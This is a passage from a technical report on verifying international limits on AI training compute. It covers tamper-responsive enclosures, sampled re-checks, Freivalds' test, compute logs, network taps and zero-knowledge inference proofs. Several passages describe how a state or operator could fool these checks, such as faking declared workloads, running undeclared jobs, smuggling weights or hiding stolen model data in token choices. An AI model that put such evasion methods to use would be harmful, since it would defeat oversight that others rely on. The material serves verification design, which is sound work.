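A certificate may also cover less than the whole device. The outer case of Entrust's nShield Connect, a larger device for storing keys, is tamper-responsive and has baffles behind its air vents. But according to Entrust's *Physical security of the nShield Connect*, the part certified to Level 3 is the module inside. For a checker, the certified boundary would have to include the accelerator and the wires between it and the checker. Even Level 4 only requires a device to erase its secrets, so an agreement that relied on disabling accelerators would need an additional test for that.

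### Cooling, repair and false alarms

Accelerators are much harder to enclose than devices that store keys because they produce far more heat. An Nvidia B200 can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so 72 of them in a rack can give off about 86 kilowatts. The enclosure wall can go between the chip and its cooling plate if the wall is very thin and conducts heat well. Otherwise the plate goes inside, and air or liquid has to carry the heat out through the wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest either passing air through metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path into the enclosure, or keeping the liquid in a closed loop and transferring its heat at the wall.

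Repairs affect how large the enclosure should be. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* uses Meta's Llama 3 figures to estimate one unexpected hardware failure for every 50,000 hours of GPU use. At that rate, a single accelerator would fail about once in 5.7 years, a tray of four about every 17 months, and a rack of 72 about every 29 days, or about 50 times in four years. If one in five of the rack's failures needed a new part, either inspectors would have to supervise ten repairs or the owner would have to seal about ten spare accelerators inside. Spares would suit Nvidia's racks better than Google's networks of AI chips, where one failed chip can disrupt the routes between the others.

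Small enclosures are easier to replace, but more connections cross their walls. In a rack-sized enclosure, the direct connections between GPUs stay inside, and the cables to other racks can all pass through a checker. If each tray had its own enclosure, those direct connections would run between enclosures and need either interlocks or encryption that both sides trusted. The rack is probably the better boundary for a rule about large training runs, provided inspectors can attend repairs, check the new parts and reseal the enclosure.

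False alarms would be very expensive if each one destroyed an accelerator. Suppose all 100,000 accelerators have their own enclosures and each enclosure gives a false alarm once a century. The owner would lose 1,000 accelerators a year. At $50,000 each, that is $50 million, or 1 per cent of the cost of the $5 billion data centre. If the alarm only erased the keys, inspectors could examine the device, give it new keys and return it to service. Petrie and Aarne also suggest that each accelerator regularly send a signal that all is well, so that inspectors can investigate any that stop sending it. At the failure rate above, hardware faults alone could stop the signals from about 48 accelerators a day at the example site, so the parties would need a quick way to tell a fault from tampering.

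### When evidence of tampering is enough

Evidence of tampering is enough for checking most claims about the past, such as how much computation a training run used, which accelerators were used or how a model scored on a test. If inspectors find a broken seal, they can stop trusting that device's records. This deters an owner who wants to avoid being caught, as long as inspections are frequent enough for the other side to respond in time.

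Claims about secrecy need a faster response to tampering, because finding a broken seal doesn't recover stolen weights. The enclosure has to erase the keys and any unencrypted data before anyone can reach them.

Promises about future chip use may require a way to disable the accelerators. Without one, an owner who expelled the inspectors late in a lawful run could exceed the cap within days, before other states could act on evidence of tampering. The enclosure would have to disable the accelerators before the owner could remove the checkers, and whoever controlled that function would have considerable power over another country's computers.

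No public evidence shows that today's enclosures could reliably do this against a government. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best of them, though they can't estimate the cost per device. That cost matters because a state would have to defeat thousands of enclosures to hide or continue a large run. Cankaya expects physical monitoring to remain necessary for the foreseeable future, with cameras, sensors or guards recording who enters and which devices they touch. His system would add seals and enclosures that generate their own keys as extra protection.

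Monitoring of this kind might be fairly cheap. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from MIRI, which also published Cankaya's draft, proposes simple enclosures, sensors, radio jamming and unannounced inspections in a guarded building. It estimates that the parts would cost less than 1 per cent as much as the cluster, but the estimate comes from a three-week research project and excludes guards' and inspectors' wages. Rival states could therefore plan to verify records of past work with tamper-evident enclosures and continuous monitoring, but they shouldn't yet rely on an enclosure to make the other side keep a promise after inspectors leave.

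## Checking a large computation with a small processor

An interlock can record what enters and leaves an accelerator, but not the arithmetic in between. A checker with a small fraction of the accelerator's computing power can't repeat all of that arithmetic, but it can repeat a few parts that the operator could not predict. For matrix multiplication, which makes up most AI computation, it can also test a whole result with far fewer operations than the accelerator needed to produce it.

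### Repeating one part in 192

The guarantee processor that Petrie and Aarne would ideally like could keep up with one of the 192 main computing units in a Blackwell chip, so it could repeat about 0.5 per cent of the chip's work. They roughly estimate that an accelerator runs ten kernels a second. A kernel is a small program that many units run at once on different data. If each of the 192 units does an equal share of every kernel, the chip completes 1,920 shares a second and the guarantee processor can repeat ten of them.

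That is enough to catch most false declarations quickly. If the operator runs a different job from the declared one, almost every share will be wrong, and the checker should detect this within a second. If only 1 per cent of the shares are wrong, a checker that picks shares at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding a wrong one within 30 seconds. A checker a thousand times weaker would need about eight hours for the same chance, still much less than the 29 days a forbidden run would take at the example site.

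Petrie and Aarne accept that a weaker processor could work. But it would take 100 seconds to repeat a share of the work that the accelerator finished in a tenth of a second, and by then the accelerator would have overwritten the data, so the checker would have to save the inputs and the result first. Its memory and access to data may therefore limit it more than its speed does.

### Committing before the sample

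The checker also needs a declaration to test. The general procedure has six steps:

1. The prover declares which operations the accelerator performs, and on which blocks of data.
2. The prover commits to the inputs and results by giving the checker a hash of each block.
3. The checker picks some of the operations at random.
4. It reads the data for those operations and confirms that the hashes match.
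5. It repeats the operations, or tests their results in a cheaper way.
6. It applies the agreed rule to the declared workload and signs a certificate saying whether the workload complied.

The certificate can be a single yes or no, so the weights, data and code never have to leave the device.

The prover must commit to all its results before the checker chooses which ones to test. If the operator knew which ten of the 1,920 shares the checker would repeat, it could have the accelerator compute only those ten correctly and spend the rest of the time on a forbidden job. Once the prover has committed to every result, any wrong one could be in the sample. The checker must also make the random choice internally, so that the operator can't predict or influence it.

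Petrie and Aarne describe two ways to declare a computation. In a static declaration, the developer describes the whole computation in advance. This suits a job with fixed steps, but not a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text through only some of its parts, chosen as it runs. In a dynamic declaration, the developer's software reports each operation as it happens, and the checker adds it to a log called a compute graph, which shows how each block of data came from earlier ones.

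At about one kilobyte per kernel, 100,000 accelerators would add a gigabyte of declarations to the log every second, so each checker would have to summarise its own part. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the description language and the checking system would take about 20 person-years to develop. They think automated checks on a dynamic log would be the most valuable breakthrough for the project, but that these need significant research first.

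Someone could also cheat by declaring work that is easy to fake. For example, they could declare that an accelerator is repeating the same multiplication, but have it submit one stored result each time. Every sampled share would be correct, and the accelerator would be free to do something else. Baker and colleagues say more research is needed on tests to detect code and data designed to fool checks that repeat only part of the work.

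Sampling declared operations also cannot detect undeclared ones. If the declared work keeps the example site busy 60 per cent of the time, the owner could use the other 40 per cent to reach the cap of 10^26 operations in about 72 days. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which describes a system for checking randomly chosen parts of a language model's work, likewise notes that even checking every part would not prove how much physical computation took place. The checker therefore needs a second limit, based on time, power or network traffic.

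### Testing a whole matrix product

In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to test a matrix product without repeating the multiplication. Suppose an accelerator returns matrix C as the product of matrices A and B. The checker picks a random list of numbers, the vector r, and computes Br, then A(Br). It also computes Cr. If C is correct, A(Br) and Cr are equal.

In a small example, A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the accelerator returns a matrix C whose last number is 51. With r = (0, 1), Br is (6, 8) and A(Br) is (22, 50), while Cr is (22, 51), so the test exposes the error. With r = (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr are both (19, 43), so the test misses it. Two of the four possible vectors of zeros and ones expose the error.

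A wrong product of any size passes one round with a probability of at most one half. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives the short proof:

- Let D be the difference AB − C. If C is wrong, D has at least one entry that is not zero. Call this entry d, and suppose it is in row j and column k.
- The two sides of the test agree only if Dr consists entirely of zeros.
- Entry j of Dr equals d times the kth number in r, plus terms that depend only on the other numbers in r.
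- Whatever those other numbers are, changing the kth from 0 to 1 changes the total by d. The total can therefore be zero for at most one of the two choices.

Each round uses a fresh vector, so a wrong product has at most a 1 in 2^20 chance (less than one in a million) of passing all 20 rounds.

Multiplying two square matrices with 8,192 rows takes about 2 × 8,192³ operations, or 1.1 trillion. One round of the test multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, which takes about 6 × 8,192² operations, or 400 million. One round therefore needs about 2,700 times fewer operations than the full product.

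| Check on one product | Operations | Chance of noticing a single wrong number |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat all of it | 1.1 trillion | Certain |
| Repeat 1/192 of it | 5.7 billion | 1 in 192 |
| Freivalds' test, 1 round | 0.4 billion | At least 1 in 2 |
| Freivalds' test, 20 rounds | 8.1 billion | More than 99.9999 per cent |

The order of events matters here too. If the accelerator had known in the small case that r would be (1, 0), it could have put any numbers in the second column of C and still passed. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) therefore has the trusted module freeze its copy of the claimed product before drawing any random vectors. The module then uses only that copy, so nobody can substitute another product after the test.

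### The cost of reading and rounding

Freivalds' test saves arithmetic, but the checker still has to read all three matrices, which take up about 400 megabytes at two bytes per number. An accelerator that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second finishes the product in less than three milliseconds. To test every product, the checker would have to read about 146 gigabytes a second, but the fastest network cards that Petrie and Aarne describe handle 100 gigabytes a second.

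*Kernel Contracts* (2026) measured how much time the test adds on three kinds of chip. For matrices with 16,384 or more rows, a simple version still added between 3 and 12 per cent. Ten rounds should add only about 0.2 per cent, judging by the number of operations alone. Most of the difference probably comes from reading the same matrices again for every round, and running the rounds together reduced the added time.

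Recomputing a few entries of C takes much less reading than Freivalds' test, because each entry depends on only one row of A and one column of B, or about 32 kilobytes of data. This is a better check for a rule about large training runs, because a cheat who substitutes another job will get nearly every entry wrong. Freivalds' test is worth the extra reading when one altered number could matter, for example when the checker has to confirm a model's score on a safety test.

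The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas accelerators round their results. The order in which a chip adds numbers changes the rounding, so A(Br) and Cr can differ slightly even when the accelerator has multiplied the matrices properly. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes two remedies. The accelerator can work with whole numbers and keep only the remainder after division by a large prime, which makes the comparison exact but would change how developers run their models. Otherwise, the checker has to accept any difference below a small tolerance. This lets small alterations through, although they would not be enough to disguise a completely different job.

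Finally, the test saves no computation when a matrix is multiplied by a single vector, because the test itself consists of such multiplications, as *Maverick* (2026) points out. This matters for inference because a model that answers one user at a time mostly multiplies matrices by single vectors.

### Slalom

*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) used Freivalds' test to let a trusted processor check an untrusted GPU. The trusted processor was a TEE, or enclave, on an Intel desktop chip. The GPU, an ordinary Nvidia graphics card, did the matrix multiplications for image-recognition networks. The enclave tested each result and did the remaining steps, which made up about 1.5 per cent of the computation for one network.

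Slalom converted the weights and inputs to whole numbers so that the test would be exact, which reduced the networks' accuracy by less than half a percentage point. It also drew the numbers in r from about a million possible values instead of two. A wrong product then has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of passing each round, so two rounds were enough. For a network with 50 layers, a wrong answer from the GPU had less than a 1 in 22 billion chance of passing the enclave's checks.

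The system produced 6 to 20 times as many verified answers per second as the enclave alone. But without checking, the GPU would have been at least 50 times as fast as the enclave, so verification still slowed it down considerably. Testing a single matrix product with up to 2,048 rows was only 4 to 8 times faster than computing it, although testing took hundreds of times fewer operations. Larger matrices did not fit in the enclave's protected memory, which made both testing and computing much slower. An AI operator is unlikely to accept the slowdown from checking every product, so a checker for a modern accelerator would have to test only a sample.

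Tramèr and Boneh also found a way to check the product of a matrix and a single vector. The weights don't change during inference, so the enclave can multiply them by a random vector once, in advance, and reuse the result. For a layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, each check then takes about 16,000 multiplications instead of 67 million, and the enclave doesn't have to read the weights again. The random vector must stay secret, because anyone who knew it could make the GPU return false results that pass the check.

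Training takes away this advantage because the weights change at every step. The numbers used in training also vary too much in size for Slalom's simple conversion to whole numbers. Tramèr and Boneh left training as an open problem.

Later work has mostly extended the method for inference. Systems that divide the work between a trusted processor and a GPU still typically use Freivalds' test on whole numbers, according to *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026). The paper's system, VeriAttn, also runs attention on the GPU. Attention is the step in which a language model computes how different parts of a text relate to each other. This step involves exponentials, which don't give whole numbers, so VeriAttn uses a version of the test that tolerates rounding.

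In all of these systems, the trusted processor can read the numbers it tests. A hash of those numbers would not be enough. *Seal, Then Sample* notes that an auditor who has only a commitment to secret weights cannot run Freivalds' test on them. A checker inside the server can run the test without revealing the weights to anyone, as long as the owner trusts the checker with them.

### Counting the operations behind a model

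A cap of 10^26 operations applies to everything that contributed to a model, including work on other accelerators and in earlier sessions. Petrie and Aarne propose a method in which every interlock keeps a log of the accelerators whose work could have influenced the data it holds:

1. The operator switches each accelerator off and on again to clear its memory.
2. Its interlock creates a new session number and sets that session's count to zero.
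3. As the accelerator works, the interlock adds to the count.
4. Whenever the accelerator sends data, the interlock sends its whole log first.
5. The receiving interlock adds any sessions that are new to it. For those it already has, it keeps the higher count.

Separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose one accelerator does 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each kept a single running total and sent it with the result, the second would return a total of 3,000, and the first would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, the log lists 2,000 for one session and 1,000 for the other, so the total is correctly 3,000.

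After 29 days at the example site, each of the 100,000 accelerators has done 10^21 operations. If they all shared one run, every log lists all 100,000 sessions and the total is 10^26. If the owner kept two groups of 50,000 apart, the logs in each group show 5 × 10^25. If anyone later combines the two groups' results, the receiving interlock will have both sets of entries and the total will be 10^26. This makes the method much more useful than a meter on the whole site, which would read 10^26 whether or not the groups were kept apart.

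Each entry takes about 28 bytes, so a log of 100,000 sessions is 2.8 megabytes. That is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators exchange during training, but it would be a burden if the accelerators sent many short messages. Petrie and Aarne suggest that some devices could combine the counts for whole groups. If the interlocks are on network cards, which don't carry traffic inside a rack, designers would have to treat each rack's 72 accelerators as a single source.

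The method assumes that the interlock can count the operations on its own accelerator. Petrie and Aarne suggest using performance counters, the code of the kernels or power readings, but the first two depend at least partly on the accelerator. A safer count is the time since the accelerator was switched on, multiplied by its top speed. Suppose the top speed is 10^15 operations a second, two and a half times what the accelerators at the example site sustain. A run on the whole site would appear to reach the cap after less than 12 days, when it had done only 4 × 10^25 operations. The owner could then use verified samples of the workload to argue for a lower figure.

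The method can also miss work whose results are all thrown away, because the accelerator then sends nothing and its count never reaches the other accelerators. Petrie and Aarne mention failed attempts to generate reasoning examples for training, which could add up in reinforcement learning.

The most obvious way to evade the count is to bring old results back as new data, for example by loading the weights from an earlier run as if they were training examples. When data leaves, the interlock signs a certificate along with the log. An honest owner who resumes a run can present that certificate, and the count continues from there. For data that arrives without a certificate, Petrie and Aarne suggest two safeguards.

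One is an explanation that an auditor has checked. The interlock records a hash of the data, and the auditor confirms that they inspected data with the same hash, perhaps by sampling it, and found that people had produced it. This check would also cover training examples written by an earlier model, which can pass on some of that model's abilities without any of its weights.

The other safeguard is a delay. The interlock accepts data only if its hash was recorded long enough ago, for example in a public blockchain. With a three-month delay, an owner who wanted 10^27 operations would need ten 29-day runs separated by nine three-month waits, which would take about three years instead of 290 days. (Petrie and Aarne give a rough minimum of 30 months.) The delay slows cheating, but the second run would still break the pledge. So for the example pledge, the parties need audited explanations, with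 the delay as an extra precaution.

Neither safeguard suits questions from users, who expect an immediate answer. Petrie and Aarne would let small amounts of data in without an explanation, provided the interlocks keep a running total of that data. A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes, so an owner would need 500 million messages of four kilobytes each to smuggle it in. The running total is needed because a large inference service might receive that many.

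### Weight snapshots and training transcripts

An earlier proposal, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), used the weights themselves as evidence. An accelerator's firmware would occasionally copy the part of the model in its memory. The owner would store the copy, and the firmware would keep a hash of it for inspectors. The firmware would have to make the copies at random times, because otherwise the owner could load harmless weights just before each one.

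A fragment of a model reveals little without a record of how the model was trained, so the owner must also keep a training transcript. This contains the settings, the training data in order and complete copies of the weights from different stages, known as checkpoints. To test a transcript, the verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints, trains from the first on the listed data and compares the result with the second. The verifier has to accept an approximate match because small hardware differences affect the result. A genuine transcript shows how much computation the run had used when the firmware took the snapshot.

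Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would have to examine if each chip took a snapshot about once every ten days. For an owner with 100,000 H100s and a limit of 1.27 × 10^26 operations, close to the cap in the example pledge, examining about 60 chips a year would give inspectors a 90 per cent chance of detecting a forbidden run within 30 days of its end. But the calculation covers only runs that reach twice the limit, since snapshots taken before a run passes the limit are not incriminating. To detect a run at the limit, inspectors would have to set their threshold lower and examine more chips.

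Forged transcripts are a bigger problem. Rerunning selected stretches of training is a method taken from proof of learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 to help developers show that they had trained a model themselves. Other researchers soon found ways to fool it. Shavit's version has to withstand a stronger opponent, because the owner has the real transcript to work from and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the original training.

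Shavit suggested that the owner commit to the settings and data before training begins. Nobody knows then what the weights will be when the firmware takes a snapshot, so the owner can't prepare a false history that leads to them. This doesn't work well for reinforcement learning, in which the model produces much of its own training data during training. Shavit also proposed requiring every run to start from random weights that the verifier can reproduce, so that an owner couldn't disguise one long run as several short ones.

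Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) tested related ideas experimentally in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. In one method, the developer commits to the random seed it will use in training. Another uses the fact that models tend to fit examples unusually well for a short time after training on them, which can show whether a particular example was really part of the training. Together, the methods caught every attack then known from research on proof of learning, but this doesn't show that they would catch a new one. Two years later, Baker and colleagues still considered the forgery problem open.

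Shavit's scheme also relies on accelerator firmware signed by the chip's maker. He recognised that a maker might help an owner disable the logging, and that the firmware could not easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. A separate checker that reads the accelerator's memory could take the snapshots instead. The log would then not depend on trusting the maker's firmware, but the accelerator could still supply false memory contents. The operation count is therefore a better basis for enforcing the cap, and snapshots are more useful for identifying the model the accelerators were training.

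### What a verified record cannot settle

If these methods work, a checker can establish an upper limit on how much computation went into a model. It can also confirm that an accelerator ran a particular piece of code, or that the model in use is the one that was tested as agreed. But the hash used to identify a model changes if even one weight changes, so the parties have to decide which later adjustments create a new model that needs a new test.

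A checker may be able to answer some other questions from the log of operations. Petrie and Aarne hope that it could eventually recognise gradient descent, the repeated adjustment of weights that distinguishes training from inference. They also suggest that a language model running inside the secure hardware could look for disguised workloads. An operator who knew how this model worked could keep altering a forbidden job until it passed. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose improving the model periodically and rerunning it on old logs, so that a state that fears exposure can never be sure its cheating will go undetected. This would not deter a state prepared to break the agreement openly.

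Checking a computation doesn't establish whether the resulting model is dangerous. Shavit notes that researchers can't reliably predict a model's abilities from the computation used to train it. A verified test score is better evidence, but only about the abilities that the test measures. Choosing limits that address the actual risk is therefore a separate task.

The checker can't confirm a declared purpose either. Training a beneficial model takes the same hardware as training a harmful one, and Shavit observes that at most the code and data differ. Sometimes even those may be the same: a model trained to find weaknesses in software can help a company repair them or help an attacker exploit them. Verifying every operation in such a run would provide no evidence of what the owner intended to do with the model. The checker therefore couldn't verify compliance with an agreement that only banned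 training for hostile purposes. The parties would have to agree on something measurable, such as a limit on operations, a list of approved code or a required test, and rely on inspectors and intelligence agencies to find out how the owner used the model afterwards.

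## Checking from outside the server, or by mathematical proof

An attached checker requires a new device beside every accelerator or in every rack, and the owner must let it stay. Other methods need less. Inspectors could record traffic outside the servers and rerun samples of the work on their own machines. The owner could supply a mathematical proof that a computation was correct. Or the parties could make do with software in the TEEs that recent accelerators already have.

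### Recording traffic and repeating samples

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which Cankaya wrote with four colleagues, would put a network tap on every wire that carries information between a cluster and the outside world. A tap copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. On an optical cable it can be a piece of glass that diverts some of the light. Combined with Cankaya's wider design, the procedure has six steps:

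1. The taps copy everything that enters or leaves.
2. A device behind each tap hashes the copy and records the time.
3. The owner keeps the original data, along with whatever it would need to repeat the work, such as the code, the weights and the random seed.
4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
5. The owner enters the matching data into a secure facility, which confirms the hashes.
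6. Machines in the facility repeat the work, compare the results with the recorded output and release a short report in an agreed format.

In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps on the outside links would have an upfront cost of less than 0.01 per cent of that of the data centre, or under $500,000 for the $5 billion example site. The links inside a data centre carry far more traffic, and he expects taps there to need to be phased in.

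Outside taps alone cannot show that a cluster is doing no undeclared work. An earlier version of the proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), argues that the verifier can be satisfied of this if the declared work accounts for all the recorded traffic, but the owner of the example site could train a forbidden model for 29 days without sending anything out. The taps would make it hard to export the model or sell its answers afterwards, because that traffic would match no declared job, but the owner could keep the model inside until the inspectors had gone. To verify the example pledge, the verifier also needs taps between racks, or good evidence that the declared work left too little spare capacity for a forbidden run.

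### Hashing at 400 gigabits a second

In *Network Traffic Hashing*, the engineering company Amodo Design tested the second step on a link that carries 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) a second. Such a link carries about 595 million packets a second if every packet is as small as the network allows.

Amodo first had to choose a hash. Ordinary checksums are fast, but it is easy to alter a message without changing its checksum. In one example, an attacker changes a payment of 1,000 to 9,000 and adjusts a few characters of padding to keep the checksum the same. The hash also has to be long enough that different packets rarely share one. At 595 million packets a second, two different packets would share a 64-bit hash after about nine seconds on average, compared with about 1,200 years for a 128-bit hash.

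A server with a 32-core processor could hash live traffic at full speed if the packets held at least 1,500 bytes, a size Amodo considers realistic. No method kept up with the smallest packets. Amodo also tried a much more compact option, Nvidia's BlueField-3, which is a network card with its own processors. Its encryption circuits reached only 162 gigabits a second because the data had to cross the card's memory twice.

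Using one server per link would take up a lot of space. If the example site had one link for each of its 100,000 accelerators, and each rack held 20 servers, the hashing servers would fill 5,000 racks, compared with about 1,400 for the accelerators. Amodo thinks servers are unlikely to be acceptable for 10,000 links or more, and some verification plans will need FPGAs or custom chips. Rivals would then have to agree on and inspect another specialised processor, although this one would only have to compute hashes.

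The two fastest methods, AES-GMAC and SipHash, both use a secret key, which creates another problem between rivals. If only the verifier knows the key, the owner can't tell whether the codes leaving the building are genuine or contain stolen data, as with the signatures in the missile-counting scheme that Simmons studied. If the owner also knows the key, it may be able to prepare two pieces of data with the same code. The verifier could perhaps disclose each key after the traffic has passed, so that the owner can check the codes before they leave. BLAKE3, which Amodo tested without a key, avoids this problem, but it kept up with live traffic only when packets held 9,000 bytes.

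### When an honest rerun gives a different answer

Rounding complicates reruns, as it does Freivalds' test, because it makes the result depend on the order of additions. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 changes nothing. But if it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. In a language model, a difference like this can occasionally change the next word, and everything after that word may then differ too.

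Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab showed how common this is in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They gave a model the same request 1,000 times, with random choice switched off, and got 80 different answers. The main cause was batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. When they rewrote the kernels to keep the order constant, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new kernels were slower. In a separate test, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42.

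Other researchers leave the model as it is and tolerate small differences. *DiFR* (Adam Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) reruns the model with the provider's random seed and measures how far each token (a word or part of a word) in the answer departs from what the rerun would have chosen. In a test with about 300 tokens from an honest provider and 300 from one that had secretly compressed its model to four-bit numbers, the method ranked the cheat as more suspicious over 99.9 per cent of the time. A second version compares compressed records of the model's internal values and needed only two tokens. *TOPLOC* (Ong and colleagues, 2025) also records internal values, in 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and made no errors in the paper's tests.

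Rerunning an answer to check it usually takes less computing power than producing it. A model has to generate an answer one token at a time, but a verifier who already has the whole text can process all the tokens together. A verifier who reruns one answer in 1,000 therefore needs well under one-thousandth of the original computing power.

Any tolerance also gives a cheat some room to hide data. A provider could choose between equally plausible words so that its choices encode pieces of a stolen model. Roy Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues studied this kind of theft in 2025. On a model with 30 billion weights, their test cut the amount of data a thief could hide by more than 99.5 per cent, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent, so a theft that would have taken two days would take more than a year. This protection is essential for an outside tap because the results of a secret training run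 could leave the building in the same way.

These experiments all concern inference, where recorded traffic is fairly easy to store. A site that produces a million tokens a second sends out about four megabytes a second, or 350 gigabytes a day. The owner can keep all of it, so the verifier can check the hash of the stored answer and then compare that answer with the rerun, allowing for small differences.

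Training traffic between racks is harder to check. The owner can't store it all and would have to recreate it when challenged, but a single different bit would change the hash. Even if the arithmetic is identical, the network may divide the data into packets differently the second time. Amodo says the most important open question in its work is how to represent traffic consistently. Until somebody solves that, taps are much closer to being able to check an inference service than a training run.

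### Whose machines repeat the work

The secure facility needs accelerators, and each side may distrust the other's. The facility would also receive model weights, prompts and code, so it could be as much of a risk to their owner as an attached checker. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure for these reruns "a tall order".

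Cankaya tries to avoid the need for a chip that both sides trust. Each side would repeat the same work on its own digital equipment and check the other's results, under physical monitoring. The only parts that both would have to trust are analogue ones they can inspect, such as a tap with no processor or memory. The version of his design on the forum LessWrong is titled *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*.

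If the two sides' machines disagree, somebody has to decide which is right. *Verde* (Arun and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to settle a similar dispute between two cloud providers. A referee compares their records at the halfway point, then halfway through whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. In a computation of a million steps, about 20 comparisons are enough to find the first step where the records differ. The referee repeats only that step, so it can be a very small machine. The method requires honest machines to give exactly the same results, so Verde includes software that makes different kinds of GPU do arithmetic in the same order. The method also requires at least one of the two machines to be honest, which is reasonable to assume if each side supplies one.

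Under this design, rivals wouldn't need to trust a chip in every server. But they would need to inspect the taps, control what leaves the secure facility, and keep any machine that has held weights from being taken back out. The design still requires inspectable hardware, but much less of it, and only in a few guarded places. Cankaya's system is still a design, and Amodo's tests cover only one of the parts it needs.

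### FlashProve

With a cryptographic proof, the verifier needs neither a rerun nor a trusted accelerator. Anthropic published a prototype called FlashProve on 2 November 2026. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights, then answers a request and proves that the committed model gave that answer. FlashProve uses a zkSNARK, a short proof that anyone can check without contacting the prover and that reveals nothing about the hidden data except that the claim is true.

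These proofs typically turn a computation into equations and combine them into polynomials, such as 3x² + 2x + 1. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree for at most d values of x. If the proof system picks x at random from p possible values, a false computation has at most a d/p chance of passing. With d of about a billion (2^30) and p of 2^120, that chance is at most 1 in 2^90. The prover must commit to its polynomials before it learns x, for the same reason that an accelerator must commit to its results before a checker picks a sample. A hash of the commitments usually supplies x, so the verifier doesn't have to take part.

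Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta with 400 billion weights, of which each token uses about 17 billion. Help Net Security gives these results for one H100 with 24 CPU cores:

- The prover handles about 110 tokens a second, so a request of 1,024 tokens takes about nine seconds.
- Each proof is 18.78 megabytes. Checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one, without a GPU.
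- Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and is good for roughly 16 million requests.
- Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model across all tests, and 94 times at the heaviest load.

Ticong explains in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the last comparison covers only prompt processing, in which a model reads many tokens together. Generating an answer takes more GPU time per token, so the ratio should be lower when the comparison includes all the work of serving a long answer. Proving every answer would still be far too expensive.

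A regulator could get most of the benefit by collecting answers that ordinary customers had received, picking 300 at random and demanding proofs for those. As with doctored checkers, a sample of that size would probably expose a provider that had used another model for 1 per cent of the answers. The 300 proofs would take one H100 about 47 minutes. But the provider must not know in advance which answers the regulator will pick.

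Proofs have become much faster to produce. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure for an earlier system, VerInf, which took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. FlashProve is more than 5,000 times faster. *Sable* (2026) describes another new system, which is 40 to 64 times faster per weight and token than zkLLM, a system from 2024, though the paper attributes part of this to a faster GPU. Sable doesn't yet hide the weights, so it suits models that are already public. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, progress over the past two years has made real-time proofs for frontier models increasingly plausible in the coming years.

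### Integer proofs of floating-point models

FlashProve's speed depends on simplifying the model. The equations in these proofs use exact arithmetic on whole numbers, whereas ordinary models use floating-point numbers and round after almost every operation. Proving each rounding step would add a large number of equations, so FlashProve proves an integer version of Llama 4 Maverick that always picks the highest-scoring token.

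The integer version is a slightly different model from the one most providers would run. Ticong reports that Anthropic compared it with 192 answers from ordinary floating-point inference, and none matched its choices at every token. The two models may still differ only slightly. If they disagreed on just 1 per cent of tokens, a 500-token answer would have less than a 1 per cent chance of matching completely.

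An honest provider that serves the floating-point model would therefore fail a strict check most of the time. It could serve the integer version instead, but that would change its product and rule out random choice between words. It could also ask the verifier to accept some deviations. FlashProve has a setting for this, but as Ticong notes, an answer that passes with accepted deviations may not have come from that model.

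*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, proposes a way to prove that ordinary floating-point inference was run correctly. The provider runs its model as usual and commits to the numbers that pass between operations. The prover then takes random blocks of the computation and proves that each result matches its recorded inputs to within the expected rounding error. Every check starts from the actual inputs, so small errors don't build up through the model.

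Because such a proof checks only a sample of blocks, a provider using Song's default settings could get nearly half of the computation wrong on every answer and still pass. Those settings would still catch a provider that switches to a cheaper model, since nearly every block would then be wrong. To catch smaller changes, the prover has to check more blocks. Lowering the error limit from the default 50 per cent to 10 per cent raises the number from 315 to 2,073, which takes about 6.6 times as much work. The prover has to check this many because a cheat could secretly generate many proofs and publish one that happened to pass. If the verifier supplies the random choice of blocks after the provider commits, a version of Song's method with somewhat weaker guarantees needs only 153 blocks.

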